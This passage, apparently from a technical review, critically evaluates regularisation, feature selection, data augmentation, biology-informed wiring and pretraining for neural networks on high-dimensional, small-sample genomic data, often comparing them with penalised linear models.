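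Even if DynaTab's lead is real, it may not come from attention. The settings chosen for Arcene use Mamba, a sequence model without attention. The researchers compared sequence models on a table of 393 proteins in 239 patients, where features outnumber samples by less than two to one. The transformer version had an accuracy of 83.4% (standard deviation 5.1 points) and the Mamba version 82.2% (2.9 points). The learned feature order beat both the original order and a random one in a permutation control, but the researchers ran their detailed tests of the design on this same protein table.

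The paper also proposes a score to predict when reordering will help. The score is 1 minus the ratio of the number of principal components needed to explain nearly all the variance to the number of features. For GLI_85 it is 0.996, which the paper presents as a high probability of success. But a table with 85 samples has at most 84 principal components, which is the number the paper reports, so a table of random numbers of the same size would score at least as high.

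On narrow tables, with at most 100 features, boosted trees such as CatBoost and XGBoost were ahead. DynaTab ranked tenth on the large narrow datasets and fourteenth on the small ones.

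## Which penalties and training choices reduce overfitting?

The architectures described so far usually have many more weights than a molecular dataset has samples. To reduce overfitting, researchers therefore also shrink the weights, remove genes during training, select genes beforehand, add noise or create artificial samples. Most of these methods clearly improve an unregularised network, and removing genes usually helps more than shrinking weights. There is much less evidence that they let a network predict better than a penalised linear model. None of the networks in this section are pretrained.

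### Shrinking the weights

*Weight decay* adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the training error, as ridge regression does. With a step size of η, each training step becomes

new w = (1 − 2ηλ)w − η × (gradient of the error)

so every weight loses a fixed proportion of its size unless the gradient restores it. On wide data, weight decay has the particular benefit of shrinking the random starting weights that training otherwise leaves unchanged, but it does so slowly. With η and λ both at 0.01, 2,000 steps remove only a third of their size.

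The penalty also has to be strong to matter, because thousands of irrelevant genes already act as a ridge penalty, as Kobak and colleagues showed. For a linear model with 20,000 uncorrelated genes and an error summed over patients, that built-in penalty is about 20,000, so adding a penalty of 100 would barely change the fit.

*Early stopping* ends training when the error on a validation set stops falling. In a linear model, gradient descent fits high-variance directions first. In the earlier example with 100 patients, where every pair of genes has a correlation of 0.1, the shared pattern carries about 12 times as much of the variation in the training samples as any other direction, so gradient descent fits it about 12 times faster. By the time it has fitted 95% of the shared pattern, it has fitted only 22% of the rest. Stopping there works well if the label follows the shared pattern. However,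 the validation patients can't be used for training.

Both methods are rotation-invariant, so neither helps a network find a few relevant genes, but a penalty on the absolute values of the weights does. Qasim and Javed (2026), in *Adaptive Norm-Based Regularization for Neural Networks*, compared penalties on 64 samples of leukaemia and normal blood-forming cells in five classes, with about 22,000 expression measurements per sample. They kept the 2,000 genes that differed most between the classes and trained a network with hidden layers of 8 and 4 units. Every version used early stopping.

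| Penalty on the network's weights | Balanced accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2% | 6.1 |
| Squared | 86.6% | 4.4 |
| Absolute and squared | 91.8% | 4.2 |
| Absolute | 96.7% | 2.0 |
| Covariance and absolute | 96.7% | 2.6 |
| Covariance and squared | 97.2% | 2.0 |

The covariance penalties, which the paper proposes, shrink weights more along directions in which a layer's inputs vary more. In a linear model whose inputs are the genes themselves, adding the covariance term to ridge regression only weakens the ridge penalty and multiplies all the predictions by the same factor. Any real advantage must therefore come from the network's non-linear part, and their lead over the plain absolute penalty is only about a third of one sample.

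The 12-point gain from the absolute penalty is more convincing, but all the scores are probably too high. Qasim and Javed chose the 2,000 genes before training and do not mention repeating the choice within each cross-validation fold. Tuning was also unreliable with so few samples. The combined penalty scored five points lower than the absolute one, even though making its squared part tiny would have made the two almost identical.

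The absolute penalty also beat the squared one in their simulations, which do not have the leakage problem. One linear task had 2,000 features, 100 of them relevant, and 375 training samples. Compared with no penalty, the squared penalty reduced test error on this task by 14%, the absolute penalty by 48%, and the covariance and absolute penalties together by 51%. The covariance and squared penalties together, which did best on the leukaemia data, reduced it by only 5%.

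### Setting a whole gene's weights to zero

An absolute penalty acts on each weight separately. In a network with 128 first-layer units, a gene drops out only if all 128 of its outgoing weights reach zero. The *group lasso* treats those weights as one vector and penalises the vector's length. After each ordinary gradient step, the software multiplies every gene's vector by

max(0, 1 − t / length)

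where the threshold t grows with the strength of the penalty. Suppose there are three units and t is 0.14.

1. After the gradient step, gene A has the outgoing weights (0.2, −0.3, 0.6), and gene B has (0.02, −0.03, 0.06).
2. The lengths of these vectors are 0.7 and 0.07.
3. Gene A's factor is 1 − 0.14/0.7 = 0.8, so its weights become (0.16, −0.24, 0.48).
4. For gene B, 1 − 0.14/0.07 is negative, so the factor is 0. All three weights become zero, and the network no longer uses the gene.

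Gene B can return only if a single gradient step makes its vector longer than 0.14. Early in training, the gradient for a gene is roughly proportional to the gene's correlation with the label. With 100 patients and 20,000 genes, a threshold high enough to exclude every noise gene would therefore also exclude real genes with correlations below about 0.4.

The group lasso also shortens the vectors of the genes it keeps, as it did with gene A. Lowering the threshold t shortens them less but also keeps noise genes. Luo and Halabi (2023), in *Sparse-Input Neural Network using Group Concave Regularization*, tried penalties that level off for long vectors. One, the minimax concave penalty, leaves a vector unchanged once its length exceeds a set multiple of t. If the multiple is 3, gene A's vector keeps its full length of 0.7, while gene B still drops out.

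In a simulation with 500 samples and 1,000 features, four of which affected the outcome non-linearly, the group lasso kept 245 features on average and still missed 29% of the relevant ones. The concave penalty kept 4.1 and missed 6%. When the outcome was yes or no, the concave penalty kept 6.5 and missed 16%. The network without feature selection predicted worst.

Luo and Halabi started training with a weak penalty and strengthened it in small steps, because networks that started with few features tended to keep using few and then jump to using all of them. They also added weight decay, since training can otherwise lower the group penalty without dropping any features, by shrinking the first layer's weights and enlarging those in later layers.

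On real data, all three group penalties predicted the survival of men with prostate cancer about equally well, and the concave ones used fewer variables. But the data were hardly wide, with 635 variables for 631 patients. The researchers had picked those variables from known clinical markers and, using published findings, from almost half a million SNPs.

LassoNet, from 2021, adds a direct linear connection from each gene to the output and puts an absolute-value penalty on each connection's weight, θ. Each of a gene's first-layer weights can be at most M times the size of its θ, so a gene whose θ reaches zero is removed from the whole network. If M is 0, the model is an ordinary lasso, and a larger M allows more non-linearity.

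*Stochastic gates*, from 2020, multiply each gene's value by a gate, a random number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts how likely each gate is to be open, and the penalty is proportional to the expected number of open gates. The penalty doesn't depend on the size of the weights, so it avoids the group lasso's shrinkage. In Luo and Halabi's simulations with 1,000 features, stochastic gates kept an average of 19 features for the numerical outcome and 41 for the yes-or-no outcome. The standard deviation for the yes-or-no outcome was 183, so some runs must have kept hundreds of features.

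### Adding genes one at a time

Deep neural pursuit, which Liu and colleagues published in 2017, starts with no genes at all.

1. Train the network on the genes chosen so far. All other genes have first-layer weights of zero.
2. For each unused gene, calculate the gradient of the error with respect to those zero weights. A long gradient vector means that adding the gene would quickly reduce the error.
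3. Repeat the calculation several times with random hidden units switched off, and average the lengths.
4. Add the gene with the largest average, and return to step 1 until the network has the required number of genes.

The network stays small throughout. With ten genes and 50 first-layer units, the first layer has 500 weights, compared with a million for 20,000 genes.

Yang and Maiti (2021), in *ENNS*, found that choosing features one at a time becomes less accurate as more are chosen. They simulated 1,000 samples with 10,000 features, five of them relevant. In the linear case, the first feature chosen was relevant 99.5% of the time, but once the network had four of the five relevant features, the next choice was right only 43% of the time. The features already chosen explain most of the signal, and what remains is hard to tell from the chance correlations of thousands of others.

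Their correction runs the whole procedure on random resamples of the data and keeps only the features selected in a minimum share of the runs, such as three out of ten. A noise feature that looks useful in one resample rarely looks useful in many others. With ten relevant features and a numerical outcome, the correction reduced the share of false selections from 41% to 13%. Part of the improvement comes from stopping early, since the original method always selects its full quota of features.

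In another simulation, every method had to choose exactly ten features. On average, the corrected method found 9.25 of the ten relevant ones, the original 8.77 and an ordinary lasso 9.62. For a yes-or-no outcome, the corrected method found 8.0 and the lasso 5.8. A neural network had generated the outcomes, which should favour network-based selection.

### Dropout and averaging

Dropout sets a random fraction q of the values in a layer to zero at each training step and divides the others by 1 − q. For a linear model with n samples and standardised genes, dropout on the inputs is on average the same as ridge regression with a penalty of

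n × q / (1 − q)

With 100 patients and half the genes dropped at each step, input dropout adds a penalty of 100, which is tiny compared with the built-in penalty of about 20,000 from uncorrelated genes. Dropping 90% of the genes would raise it only to 900. Input dropout therefore does little for a linear model on very wide data. A network is not linear, but this is a reason not to expect much from input dropout there either.

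Dropout on hidden units trains many smaller networks that share weights, and the final prediction approximates their average. Researchers can also train several networks separately and average them. If the errors of any two networks have a correlation of c, the variance of the average of K networks is

c + (1 − c) / K

times the variance of one. With a correlation of 0.6, averaging 50 networks removes 39% of the variance, and no number of networks can remove more than 40%. Averaging cancels differences due to random starting weights. It cannot cancel errors that all the networks make because they learned the same chance correlations from the same patients. Training each network on a different resample lowers the correlation, but each one then sees only about 63% of the patients.

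### Choosing genes before training

A *filter* scores each gene against the label and passes the best ones to a model. The F test, for example, divides the variance of a gene's expression between classes by its variance within each class. Other filters also penalise a gene for resembling those already chosen. *KGroups* divides the range of scores into bins and takes the best gene from each. It was 123 times faster on average than filters that compare genes with one another.

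The paper tested three kinds of filter with six classifiers on its 14 biological datasets. The table shows accuracies on five of them when a random forest scored the genes.

| Dataset | All genes | Highest scores | High scores, low overlap | KGroups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLAML, leukaemia | 95.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GLI_85, glioma | 84.6% | 95.3% | 96.5% | 98.8% |
| Prostate | 89.7% | 97.0% | 96.1% | 96.1% |
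| Smokers, lung cancer | 70.2% | 76.5% | 76.5% | 78.6% |
| TOX_171 | 91.2% | 83.1% | 86.0% | 84.3% |

Filtering improved the best accuracy on 13 of the 14 datasets, all except TOX_171. However, each filter's score is the best of 594 results, from 99 choices of how many genes to keep and six classifiers, and the KGroups scores are also the best of seven versions. The paper also does not mention repeating the gene selection within each cross-validation fold.

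On GLI_85, none of the more than 40 models that Bin Habib and colleagues tested exceeded 86%. A simple filter followed by an untuned classifier is unlikely to beat all of them by 13 points, so the measurement method probably accounts for much of the gain.

A fair test of a filter also compares the genes it selects with the same number chosen at random. *On the (In)Significance of Feature Selection in High-Dimensional Datasets* (2025) did this on 30 datasets and concluded that most published claims of feature importance in such data fail the test, especially for gene expression. Correlation between genes can explain this result. If every pair of genes has a correlation of 0.1, the pattern they all share accounts for 92% of the variance in the average of 100 random genes. When the label follows that pattern, almost any 100 genes are enough to predict it.

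### Would new samples give the same genes?

Even when a selection method improves predictions, the genes it picks may not be the ones that matter. Suppose 20 of 20,000 independent genes each have a correlation of 0.3 with a disease, and the rest are unrelated to it. Two teams each study 100 patients and keep the 100 genes with the strongest correlations. Each list will contain about 11 of the correlated genes and 89 unrelated ones, and the two lists will share only about seven genes.

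*StackFeat RL* (2026) also reports that, in gene-expression data, many different sets of genes predict about equally well, and small changes in the data can completely change which genes are selected. The elastic net reduces this problem by keeping groups of correlated genes, but it then selects 170–200 genes, too many for a practical clinical test.

*A Comparative Study of Feature Selection Methods for EHR Diagnosis Codes* (2026) used several methods to select 100 diagnosis codes from health records for predicting opioid use disorder, and repeated each selection on resamples of the training data. On average, two elastic net lists shared about 82 codes, two gradient boosting lists shared 87, and two lists from the most stable method shared 99. Agreement between separate groups of patients would probably be lower, because resamples of one dataset have many patients in common. A stable list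 is also not necessarily correct, since a method that always picked the first 100 codes alphabetically would produce the same list every time.

In networks, the random starting weights also affect which features are selected. *You Only Train Once* (2025) describes a network that selects genes while learning to predict. Different random starts gave different genes, but the biological processes involved were consistent. Small gene sets changed more than large ones because one correlated gene can easily replace another. The processes may therefore be safer to report than the individual genes.

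*Stability selection* uses the disagreement between resamples to clean up a list. It runs a selection method, often the lasso, on many resamples and calculates for each gene

selection frequency = (resamples in which the method selected the gene) / (all resamples)

It then keeps the genes whose frequency exceeds a threshold. Yang and Maiti's correction works in much the same way. *RobustModelMaker* (2026) points out that a gene that fails the threshold may still be informative, for instance because it carries the same information as a gene that was kept.

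### Creating artificial samples

The simplest way to enlarge a dataset is to mix pairs of samples. The artificial sample and its label are

x = a × x₁ + (1 − a) × x₂ and y = a × y₁ + (1 − a) × y₂

where a is a random number between 0 and 1. A linear model that fits the two original samples exactly also fits every mixture of them exactly, so mixing adds nothing to a linear model that interpolates. For a network, it encourages predictions that change linearly between samples, which makes the network behave more like a linear model.

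A related method, SMOTE, creates new samples by mixing a sample with one of its nearest neighbours of the same class. On wide data, the nearest neighbour is nearly arbitrary because all the distances are similar. The mixtures also look unlike real samples. With 20,000 independent standardised genes, a real sample lies about 141 from the origin, but the midpoint of two samples lies about 100 from it.

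Deep generative models instead learn the distribution of the data and draw new samples from it. Because they learn from the same patients, they also learn the chance correlations. If a noise gene has a correlation of 0.4 with the label in 100 patients, a generator that reproduces the data accurately will give it a correlation of 0.4 in 10,000 artificial patients. A correlation that could easily be chance in the original data then looks extremely statistically significant.

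In *Below what training size do deep tabular generators stop beating trivial baselines?*, Shrivastava (2026) tested generators on ordinary narrow tables, and published the hypothesis and analysis plan before the main runs. The study cut eight public datasets down to between 200 and 20,000 rows and compared three deep generators with four simple methods: sampling each column independently, a statistical model of the correlations between columns, and two versions of SMOTE. It scored each method by training classifiers only on the artificial rows and measuring their AUROC on real data.

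The deep generators were hardly ever ahead, so the expected threshold did not appear. In 23 of the 24 combinations of dataset and deep generator, the generator never beat the best simple method by more than the random variation between runs, at any size. The best simple method beat all three deep generators on 62% of the datasets at the three smallest sizes, and on all of them from 2,000 rows upwards. However, in 81% of the comparisons, the gap between the top two methods was smaller than the variation between runs.

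Subsampling a large table may also be a poor way to simulate a small one. On four clinical datasets that were small to begin with, a deep generator came first on two and tied on a third, but its leads were smaller than the random variation.

Training on artificial rows seldom worked better than training on real ones. With 200 rows, the best simple method scored within 0.017 of classifiers trained on real rows and beat them on only two of the eight datasets. The experiment did not add artificial rows to the real ones, so it does not directly measure the benefit of a larger training set. Wide tables should be harder for generators, since a generator for 20,000 genes has to learn about 200 million pairwise correlations from the same few patients.

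### Do the gains hold up against linear models?

Most of these studies compared regularised networks mainly with other networks. Neither Qasim and Javed nor Luo and Halabi included a linear model, even though the true relationship was linear in half of Qasim and Javed's simulations. The table shows two direct comparisons by Yang and Maiti.

| Task | Network | Penalised linear model |
|---|---|---|
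| Vitamin B2 production by 71 bacterial samples, 4,088 genes (squared error) | 0.268 | 0.286, lasso |
| Prostate tumour or normal tissue, 102 samples, 5,966 genes (accuracy) | 95.6% | 95.0%, support vector machine with an absolute penalty |

In both experiments, the network used the corrected gene selection followed by an absolute penalty. Each split had only 15 test samples for the bacteria and 21 for the prostate data. The bacterial errors varied by about 0.12 between splits, far more than the gap of 0.018. The prostate gap amounts to about an eighth of one test sample.

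Chen, Weiss and Liu (2022), in *Graph Convolutional Network-based Feature Selection for High-dimensional and Low-sample Size Data*, reported a larger advantage for their method, GRACES. It had a higher AUROC than lasso-based selection and five other methods on five of six gene-expression datasets. Like deep neural pursuit, GRACES adds genes one at a time. It also links similar patients in a graph, adds noise to the weights and averages each gene's score with its F-test score. A support vector machine then makes predictions from the chosen genes.

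However, the researchers trained on only 20% of each dataset (17 tumours for GLI_85) and used 50% (about 42 tumours) to choose settings. They explain that every method would have done extremely well with larger training sets. They also limited every method to ten genes. The plain F test performed well and consistently under the same conditions, and it takes a tiny fraction of the computing time.

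None of these studies tested elastic net regression on all the genes, although it is usually a stronger competitor than the lasso when genes are correlated. Even the advantage of a shorter gene list is doubtful. On the prostate data, Yang and Maiti's network used a median of 15 genes and the lasso 36, but the linear support vector machine used 16.

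## Does building biological knowledge into the network help?

The penalties in the previous section treat all genes alike when training begins. A network with few labelled samples might benefit from what biologists already know, such as which genes take part in the same process. Several designs use this knowledge to cut the number of trained weights in the first layer. If such a network predicts better than a plain one, the gain may come from the knowledge or from having fewer weights, and only a control with wrong knowledge can separate the two. Researchers trained all the networks below from scratch on labelled samples, except that one first learned from a database of biological facts.

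### Predicting a gene's weights from a description

In a plain network with 100 first-layer units, every gene has 100 weights of its own. A *weight-predicting network* obtains them indirectly:

1. The researcher gives each gene a description, which is a list of, say, 50 numbers.
2. A small second network takes the description as input and outputs the gene's 100 first-layer weights.
3. The same small network does this for every gene, which fills the whole first layer.
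4. The main network predicts the labels. Training then adjusts the small network and the main network's later layers, but never the first-layer weights directly.

If the small network has a single layer, it has 50 × 100 = 5,000 weights regardless of the number of genes, while a plain first layer for 20,000 genes has 2 million. Genes with similar descriptions also get similar weights, which makes it harder for one noise gene to get a large weight because of a chance correlation with the label.

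If the small network is a single linear layer, the first-layer weights are W = EB, where E holds the descriptions, one row per gene, and B holds the small network's weights. The main network then receives a sample x only through xE, which is 50 fixed weighted sums of all the genes. If the descriptions come from a principal component analysis of the same table, these sums are the principal components. A deeper small network is more flexible, but it still depends on descriptions that reflect what matters for the label.

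### Descriptions computed from the training table

*Diet Networks* (Romero, Carrier and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method for genotypes. The task was to assign 3,450 people to 26 populations using 315,345 variants. Each variant was best described by the shares of people in each population who carry 0, 1 and 2 copies of it, 78 numbers in all. Using this description reduced the trained weights in the first layer from 31.5 million to 7,900.

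The network misclassified 7.4% of people, compared with 8.3% for a plain network. However, the 7.4% came from a version that was also trained to reproduce its input, which acts as regularisation. With the same extra task, the plain network's error was 7.8%, so the two networks differ by about two people in each test set of 690. The descriptions also use the population labels, so the 7.4% is too low if the test people were counted in the descriptions, and the paper does not say that they were left out.

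*Weight Predictor Network with Feature Selection for Small Sample Tabular Biomedical Data* (Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues, 2022) adapted the idea to gene expression. The method, WPFS, approximates each patient's profile as a mixture of about 50 typical patterns and describes each gene by its level in those patterns. A second small network gives each gene a score between 0 and 1 that multiplies its weights, and a penalty on the scores encourages the network to drop genes. Together, these changes removed about 90% of the trained weights.

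On nine datasets with 102 to 200 samples each, WPFS had an average balanced accuracy of 76.5%, compared with 75.3% for a plain network. The true lead is probably smaller, because the paper lists the test accuracy for six strengths of the penalty, and the main score for each dataset is the best of the six. Using the same strength for all the datasets gives an average of at most 76.0%.

Reducing the number of weights did not help by itself. A version of Diet Networks that described each gene by the distribution of its values did worse than the plain network on eight of the nine datasets.

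A follow-up, *GCondNet* (Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues, 2022), builds one graph per gene, linking patients with similar expression of that gene. A small graph network turns each graph into the gene's first-layer weights. Over the first 200 training steps, GCondNet gradually replaces these predicted weights with ordinary free ones, so the final network has as many weights as a plain one. The method therefore mainly changes where training starts. On 12 datasets with 72 to 200 samples, it averaged about 79%, against 76.6% for the plain network. The gain was largest on GLI_85, at 7 to 9 points.

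Replacing the similarity links between patients with random ones made GCondNet slightly less accurate, but it still ranked ahead of all 14 competing methods. The graph network still received each gene's expression values, so this control shows only that the similarity links added little.

Neither of these two papers compared its method with a penalised linear model. The most similar baseline was LassoNet, which includes the lasso as a special case, but it did no better than guessing and could not fit even the training data. Results from other studies suggest that leaving out this comparison matters. On the prostate dataset, WPFS and GCondNet reached 89% to 90%. Yang and Maiti's linear support vector machine reached 95.0% on the same 102 samples, and the lasso in Bin Habib and colleagues' comparison reached 91.2%, though on different splits.

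### Descriptions from a knowledge graph

The methods so far compute their descriptions from the training table, so they add no biological knowledge. PLATO, introduced in *Enabling tabular deep learning when d≫n with an auxiliary knowledge graph* (Ruiz, Ren and colleagues, 2023), adds some through a knowledge graph with 108,447 nodes and about 3 million links. Some nodes are genes and others are things such as bodily functions. A link might record that one gene activates another.

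PLATO first learns a description of every node in the graph by training a model to tell real links from false ones, without using the patient data. During training on the labelled samples, it mixes each gene's description with those of its neighbours, in proportions that depend on the sample's expression values. A small shared network then turns each mixed description into first-layer weights.

Ruiz and colleagues tested PLATO on six wide datasets from research on how tumours and cancer cells respond to drugs. They tried 500 random combinations of settings for each model and scored it by the correlation between predicted and measured values. The table shows the scores of all four methods, averaged over the datasets in each study.

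| Method | Data | Trained weights, plain network | Trained weights, this method | Plain network | This method | Best linear model in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diet Networks | 3,450 people, 315,345 variants | 31.5 million (first layer) | 7,900 (first layer) | 7.8% errors | 7.4% errors | 9.3% errors, on principal components |
| WPFS | 9 sets of 102–200 samples, 3,312–19,993 genes | – | about 90% fewer | 75.3% | 76.5% | none |
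| GCondNet | 12 sets of 72–200 samples, 3,312–22,283 genes | – | the same by the end of training | 76.6% | 79.2% or 79.4%, by type of graph | none |
| PLATO | 6 sets of 286–924 samples, 12,693–19,902 genes | 200,529–820,097 | 17,154–61,890 | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.39, lasso |

PLATO's lead over the plain network is large partly because the plain network did badly. On the largest dataset, with 924 samples, the plain network's correlation was 0.04, while ridge regression reached 0.55, XGBoost 0.73 and PLATO 0.77. PLATO beat the better of ridge regression and the lasso by 0.22 on that dataset and by 0.05 to 0.10 on three others, and practically tied with it on the remaining two. None of the four papers included an elastic net.

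There is some evidence that PLATO benefits from the content of its graph. On the breast cancer dataset, PLATO reached a correlation of 0.58 with the full graph. Deleting half of the links at random lowered this to 0.41, below ridge regression's 0.54, even though deleting links doesn't change the number of trained weights. Diet Networks, which also has few weights but uses no outside knowledge, averaged only 0.13 over the six datasets, worse than the plain network.

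But the links that remain in an incomplete graph are still correct. A stricter control would keep the number of links the same and connect the nodes at random, which Ruiz and colleagues did not do. PLATO's advantage also disappeared on four larger datasets, with 10,064 to 16,730 samples, where it performed about as well as XGBoost.

### Networks wired by known pathways

Other researchers use biological knowledge to decide which connections a network has. Databases such as Reactome and KEGG list *pathways*, groups of genes that work together in a process such as cell division. In a pathway-wired network, each unit in the first hidden layer stands for one pathway, and a gene connects to that unit only if the database lists it in the pathway. The software enforces this with a mask, a table of ones and zeros that multiplies each weight in a full layer by one to keep it or by zero to remove it.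 With 10,000 genes and 300 pathways, a full layer has 3 million weights, and a mask that removes 98% of them leaves 60,000. A second layer can group pathways into broader processes in the same way.

*Biology‐informed neural networks learn nonlinear representations from omics data* describes DCell as a foundational example. DCell predicts yeast growth from genotype. The best-known cancer model is P-NET, published in 2021. It predicts the state of a prostate cancer from its mutations and gene copy numbers, and its connections are based on the Reactome pathway database.

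Researchers must make many choices when they turn a database into a network. For example, some pathways contain both genes and other pathways, and *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration* points out that there is no standard way to convert such a hierarchy into layers. The databases also contain mistakes, but these may do limited harm, since Nordenstorm, Baghdassarian and colleagues (2026) report in *Biologically informed neural network models are robust to spurious interactions via self-pruning* that such networks can prune false interactions themselves.

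### What happens when the wiring is random

Comparing a pathway-wired network with a fully connected one cannot show whether the pathways matter, because the two also differ in their number of weights. In *Sparsity is All You Need*, Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025) controlled for this by comparing 15 published models, including P-NET, with randomized versions. They replaced pathway-based connections with random ones, keeping the number of connections per unit the same. For models that used pathways in other ways, such as the pathway images described earlier, they shuffled which genes belonged to which pathway. They trained both versions of each model on 20 random splits of the data.

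The random version was significantly better than the real wiring for three of the 15 models (MPVNN, DeepKEGG and PathDNN), and the other 12, including P-NET, showed no significant difference. Because the 20 splits reuse the same samples, the tests probably overstate the evidence for those three. However, Caranzano and colleagues reused the original models' settings for the random versions, which should have favoured the real wiring.

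For five of the models, the researchers repeated the comparison with 30 different random wirings, and the averages were consistent with the first result. They also removed the most predictive features step by step, in case these were hiding a benefit from the pathways, but the pathway-based and randomly wired versions still performed alike.

Researchers also use pathway-wired networks to find out which genes matter in a disease. Random wiring did about as well at this too. With the real wiring, 21 of the 100 features that DeepKEGG ranked most important were known to be related to tumours, compared with 20 with random wiring.

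In *Large sample size and nonlinear sparse models outline epistatic effects*, Verplaetse, Passemiers and colleagues (2023) separated the effect of having fewer weights from the effect of correct biological knowledge. They used the protein-coding DNA of 3,318 patients with inflammatory bowel disease and 480 controls. They counted 16 types of variant in each of 23,177 genes, and one small network, shared by all genes, turned each gene's counts into a single number. They then compared several ways of combining these numbers.

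| Model | Trained weights | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model on 1.7 million single variants | 1,734,301 | 0.728 |
| Genes fully connected to a hidden layer | 6,515,063 | 0.743 |
| Genes connected directly to the output | 24,379 | 0.753 |
| Each gene connected to one KEGG pathway | 25,503 | 0.758 |
| Each gene connected to one random unit | 25,503 | 0.759 |
| Average of 100 randomly wired networks | 25,503 each | 0.774 |

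Replacing the fully connected layer with the pathway layer raised the AUROC by 0.015. Using random groups instead of pathways changed it by only 0.001, so the gain came from having fewer connections. Methods that learned which connections to keep did worse than random wiring, perhaps because choosing connections gave the network another way to fit noise. Averaging many random wirings helped more than any single arrangement.

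The results give only weak support to Verplaetse and colleagues' interpretation that genes interact in the disease. The network that connects genes directly to the output, where genes cannot interact, scored only 0.005 below the pathway network, and the scores of these networks varied by about 0.01 between repetitions. The sparse network beat the linear model only when the researchers used at least 80% of the people, or about 3,000.

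This was not a strong test of biological knowledge, though. Two thirds of the genes were in no KEGG pathway, so they shared one extra unit, and each remaining gene kept only one of its pathways. Giving genes all their listed pathways did not help either (AUROC 0.756).

The controls therefore support the explanation that pathway wiring helps by reducing the number of weights. Random groups probably do so well because genes are correlated and almost any group of them reflects the pattern they share, as with the randomly chosen genes in the previous section. Real pathways could still help with a label that depends on one particular process, if the database lists the right genes. Caranzano and colleagues suggest that current databases are too incomplete for this and describe pathways as fixed, although disease can change them.

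### Gene annotations in linear models

A linear model can use the same knowledge, for example through a penalty on the squared difference between the weights of each pair of linked genes, which encourages those genes to have similar weights. Ruiz and colleagues tried a lasso with this penalty, using the gene-to-gene links in their graph. It averaged 0.33 over the six datasets, compared with 0.39 for an ordinary lasso, though it did better than the ordinary lasso on one of them.

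Another way to use biological knowledge is to let the model treat one group of genes differently from the rest. In the fruit fly study, Klimkowski Arango and Morgante split the genes into those with a given function in the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of gene functions, and all the others. They estimated separately for each group how large the genes' effects tend to be, and repeated this for about 2,600 functions in each sex.

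Most gene functions left the accuracy unchanged or lowered it, but a few seemed to raise it considerably. For starvation resistance in males, the genes involved in regulating glucose increased the correlation between predicted and measured values from 0.45 to 0.54. In females, the best of the 2,628 functions reached a correlation of 0.48, below the 0.50 of the best model without annotations.

The gain in males is hard to interpret because the researchers chose the best functions by their test accuracy. The increase of 0.09 is almost three standard errors of a single score, but if 2,580 useless functions had independent scores, the highest would be about 3.5 standard errors above the average by chance. The scores are not independent, since they all come from the same flies and largely the same genes, so luck probably explains less of the gain than this suggests. With the other linear model,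 the top function in males was a defence response to wounds, which the researchers could not clearly link to starvation. Choosing the function within each training set, and comparing it with random groups of the same number of genes, would show how much of the gain is real.

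## Can pretraining on large biological datasets make up for few samples?

Labelled samples are scarce, but public archives contain expression data for tens of millions of single cells and more than ten thousand tumours. Pretraining on such data can teach a network how genes vary together before fine-tuning adapts it to a task with few labelled samples. Pretraining usually hides some of a sample's values and trains the network to predict them from the rest, which requires no labels. On the most heavily tested tasks, the gains over simple models have been small or disputed.

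### What unlabelled samples can add

Suppose that 100 of 20,000 genes take part in one process, with a correlation of 0.2 between every pair of them, and that the other genes vary independently. The outcome depends on how active the process is. Principal component analysis can look for the process without any labels, but chance correlations get in the way. By a standard formula, the share of the true direction that it recovers (the squared cosine of the angle between the true and estimated directions) is about

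(1 − γ/ℓ²) / (1 + γ/ℓ)

where γ is p/n and ℓ is the extra variance along the direction, here about 20. If ℓ² is below γ, the analysis finds nothing. With 100 samples it recovers 5% of the direction, with 1,000 samples about half, and with 10,000 samples 90%.

A model pretrained on 10,000 tumours could therefore summarise each patient by, say, 50 such patterns instead of 20,000 genes. With 100 labelled patients, the strongest correlation expected by chance between the label and 50 unrelated patterns is about 0.23, compared with 0.4 for 20,000 genes.

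The gain shrinks as the target dataset grows. With 5,000 target samples, we could recover 82% of the shared direction without pretraining. Pretraining also adds little when the pattern is very strong. When all pairs of genes have a correlation of 0.1, as in the earlier example, 100 patients are enough to recover about 90% of the shared direction. If the label depends on one gene that varies independently of the others, a summary of shared patterns may discard that gene.

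### How a cell becomes a list of tokens

Single-cell transformers treat a cell rather like a sentence, with genes as the words. Geneformer, from 2023, learned from about 30 million cells. It uses the order of the genes in place of their expression values:

1. Divide each gene's count by the cell's total count, so that cells with more RNA readings do not look different.
2. Divide the result by the gene's typical non-zero value across all the pretraining cells.
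3. Drop the genes with a value of zero, sort the others from highest to lowest and keep at most the first 2,048.

The second step divides each gene's value by its typical value, which moves distinctive genes up the list. A gene needed in every cell might have a value of 40 where 50 is typical, which gives 0.8. A regulatory gene with a value of 3 where 1 is typical gets 3 and ranks higher. Pretraining hides 15% of the genes in the list, and the network predicts which gene belongs in each gap.

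scGPT, from 2024, learned from about 33 million cells and keeps a coarse version of the values. Each token is the sum of three vectors: one for the gene, one for its expression level and one for its condition, such as whether experimenters altered that gene. The levels are bins that scGPT computes separately for each cell, so the top bin always means "high for this cell". During pretraining, the network predicts the expression of some genes from that of the others.

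Leaving out zeros also makes attention practical to compute. A cell with 20,000 genes, 90% of them zero, becomes 2,000 tokens, so attention compares 4 million pairs instead of 400 million.

### Predicting what happens when a gene changes

The most contested test of these models is perturbation prediction. Experimenters use CRISPR tools to raise or lower the activity of a chosen gene in living cells, then measure the activity of all the other genes. Testing every pair of genes this way would cost too much, so a model that could predict the effects of untested perturbations would be very useful.

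Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five pretrained models (scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE) and two deep networks without this kind of pretraining (GEARS and CPA). scBERT, Geneformer and UCE were not built to predict the effects of gene perturbations, so the researchers added a ridge regression that converts their output into expression values.

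The first experiment used leukaemia cells of the K562 line, in which experimenters had activated 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes. The data contain 19,264 genes. The researchers fine-tuned the models on all the single activations and half of the pairs, then predicted the other 62 pairs, and repeated this with five random splits. Neither of their two baselines used any data on pairs:

- *No change* predicts the expression of untreated cells.
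- *Additive* adds up the two single effects, so its prediction is (expression with A) + (expression with B) − (expression in untreated cells).

They measured the error as

√Σ(predicted − observed)²

over the 1,000 most highly expressed genes. Every deep model had a substantially larger error than the additive baseline. The result was the same for other sets of genes, and for *Pearson delta*, the correlation between the predicted and observed changes from untreated cells.

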